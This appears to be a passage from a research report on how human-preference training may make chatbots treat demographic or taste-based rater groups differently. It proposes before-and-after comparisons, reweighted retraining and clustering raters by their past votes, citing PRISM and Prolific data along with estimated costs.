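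Profiles are also a crude substitute for what users reveal about themselves. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* acknowledges that inserting survey facts into a prompt makes the experiment cleaner than most real uses of demographic information, but also artificial. Cues taken from real conversations would be more realistic, but they usually change the wording of the question too.

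To link the effect to training, the researchers would run the same test on the version from before training. If the answers to the two profiles differed slightly before training and a lot afterwards, training made the chatbot more sensitive to age. Williams, Carroll and colleagues came closest to this with their simulated therapy users, because they knew how the model behaved before training and controlled the notes about each user.

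Finally, people in each age group should choose between the answer written for the 25-year-old and the one written for the 65-year-old. If each group prefers the answer meant for it, the chatbot wins approval by treating the groups differently. If older people prefer the answer meant for the 25-year-old, the chatbot is stereotyping them in a way that doesn't please them.

### Retraining with different weights

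Even a before-and-after comparison can't show that a particular group's ratings caused the change. The direct test is to retrain the chatbot from the same starting point on the same ratings, but with more weight on one group's.

Suppose bloc A supplies 70% of the ratings and bloc B 30%, and the blocs always prefer opposite answers. If the starting model gives both answers equally often and β is 0.1, the standard formula predicts a sudden switch:

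| Weight on each of B's ratings | B's share of the total weight | How often the trained model gives A's preferred answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 99.98% |
| 2 | 46% | 82% |
| 2⅓ | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 56% | 7% |

Real groups agree about many answers, so the change would probably be much smaller. As a control, the researchers should give the same extra weight to a random set of raters of the same size as B. If that changes the answers just as much, the effect doesn't come from B's tastes.

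Ali and colleagues compared the two ends of this scale, since each version learned from only one group. Zhao and colleagues did much the same with poll answers, and their results suggest that a model can learn to please one group without becoming much worse at matching others. On questions where groups' most common answers differed, training on a group raised the match with its own answer from 29% to 41%, while the match with other groups' answers fell only from 29% to 28%. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from questions on which the model had previously matched neither answer.

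Two other studies change how groups influence the reward model. Gopinadh and colleagues trained separate reward models for clusters of simulated raters and reported that the gap in accuracy between the groups shrank by 6.3 points. But they tested on a quarter of the raters, with only about 80 comparisons per group. Each group's accuracy therefore has a standard error of about 5.5 points, so the smaller gap could easily be chance.

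*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) proposes training a reward model to predict each demographic group's choices equally well. This can help if groups agree on most answers but the model has learned less about some groups. But if two groups always disagree, every correct prediction for one is wrong for the other, so equal accuracy means 50% for both, which is no better than chance.

### Looking for blocs without labels

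A test that compares only age groups will miss a group of raters who love compliments but come from every age group. Researchers can find such groups by sorting raters by their past choices. They would use half of each person's votes to form the groups and the other half to check that the groups still disagree, then run the before-and-after comparison on those groups.

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) grouped raters by descriptions of their values. In each of three large datasets, these clusters predicted ratings better than the best demographic grouping did. In one dataset, every demographic group was spread almost evenly across four clusters. In another, built from opinion polls, the clusters largely matched people's political ideology, although the method had no demographic data. Demographic labels may therefore work well for political questions but badly for others.

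Prolific's own search for blocs was less successful. Prolific correctly predicted which chatbot's answers a person would prefer about 66% of the time. Sorting people into hidden classes with different preferences did not improve the predictions, and adding information about a rater's past judgements barely helped. This is evidence against large blocs with strongly opposed tastes, but it isn't conclusive because there was little data to sort most people by. Only 9,681 raters had made at least two comparisons, and 2,386 had made five or more.

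Prolific did find large differences between what it calls judgement archetypes, such as votes where one answer was better on almost everything and votes where the winner was better written but no more accurate. For the most frequently compared pairs of models, a model's share of wins differed by 25 to 40 percentage points between archetypes, far more than between demographic groups.

Prolific assigns these archetypes to votes after the fact, so they are not yet voting blocs. If one model writes well and the other is accurate, the votes decided on style will go to the one that writes well. People tended to repeat the same archetype, 2.7 times as often as chance would predict, so some of this may be a lasting trait. To show that, researchers would have to sort people by their earlier votes and predict their later ones. Prolific is now recontacting participants to test whether psychological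 measures predict how they judge.

The PRISM dataset would suit a first search because it records which person made each choice. Raj reports that 1,391 of its participants with complete demographic data supplied 26,876 comparisons, about 19 each. That is enough to notice someone who nearly always picks the longer answer, but not to measure a mild preference. To find out how training changed these people's approval, they or others like them would also have to judge a model from before and after training.

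Giving the same people the same comparisons twice would also help distinguish indecision from a preference shared by a group of raters. Prolific plans to do this but had not done so by June 2026.

### Who could run the whole test

No published study appears to have applied all these steps to a commercial chatbot. Outsiders usually don't have access to the version from just before training on approval. Developers of open models such as Llama sometimes publish earlier versions, but the finished model may have had several kinds of training that the earlier one lacked, as in Juzek and Ward's study of overused words. Normally, only the developer can retrain a commercial chatbot with new weights, because outsiders don't have the ratings.

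The comparison between two age groups would cost little by the standards of AI companies. HUMAINE paid participants £9 an hour, and a typical comparison took about 15 minutes, so 1,570 votes from each group would cost about £7,000 in participants' pay. A developer could supply the two versions under neutral names and let an outside organisation recruit the raters and publish the group gains, without releasing the model or its training data.
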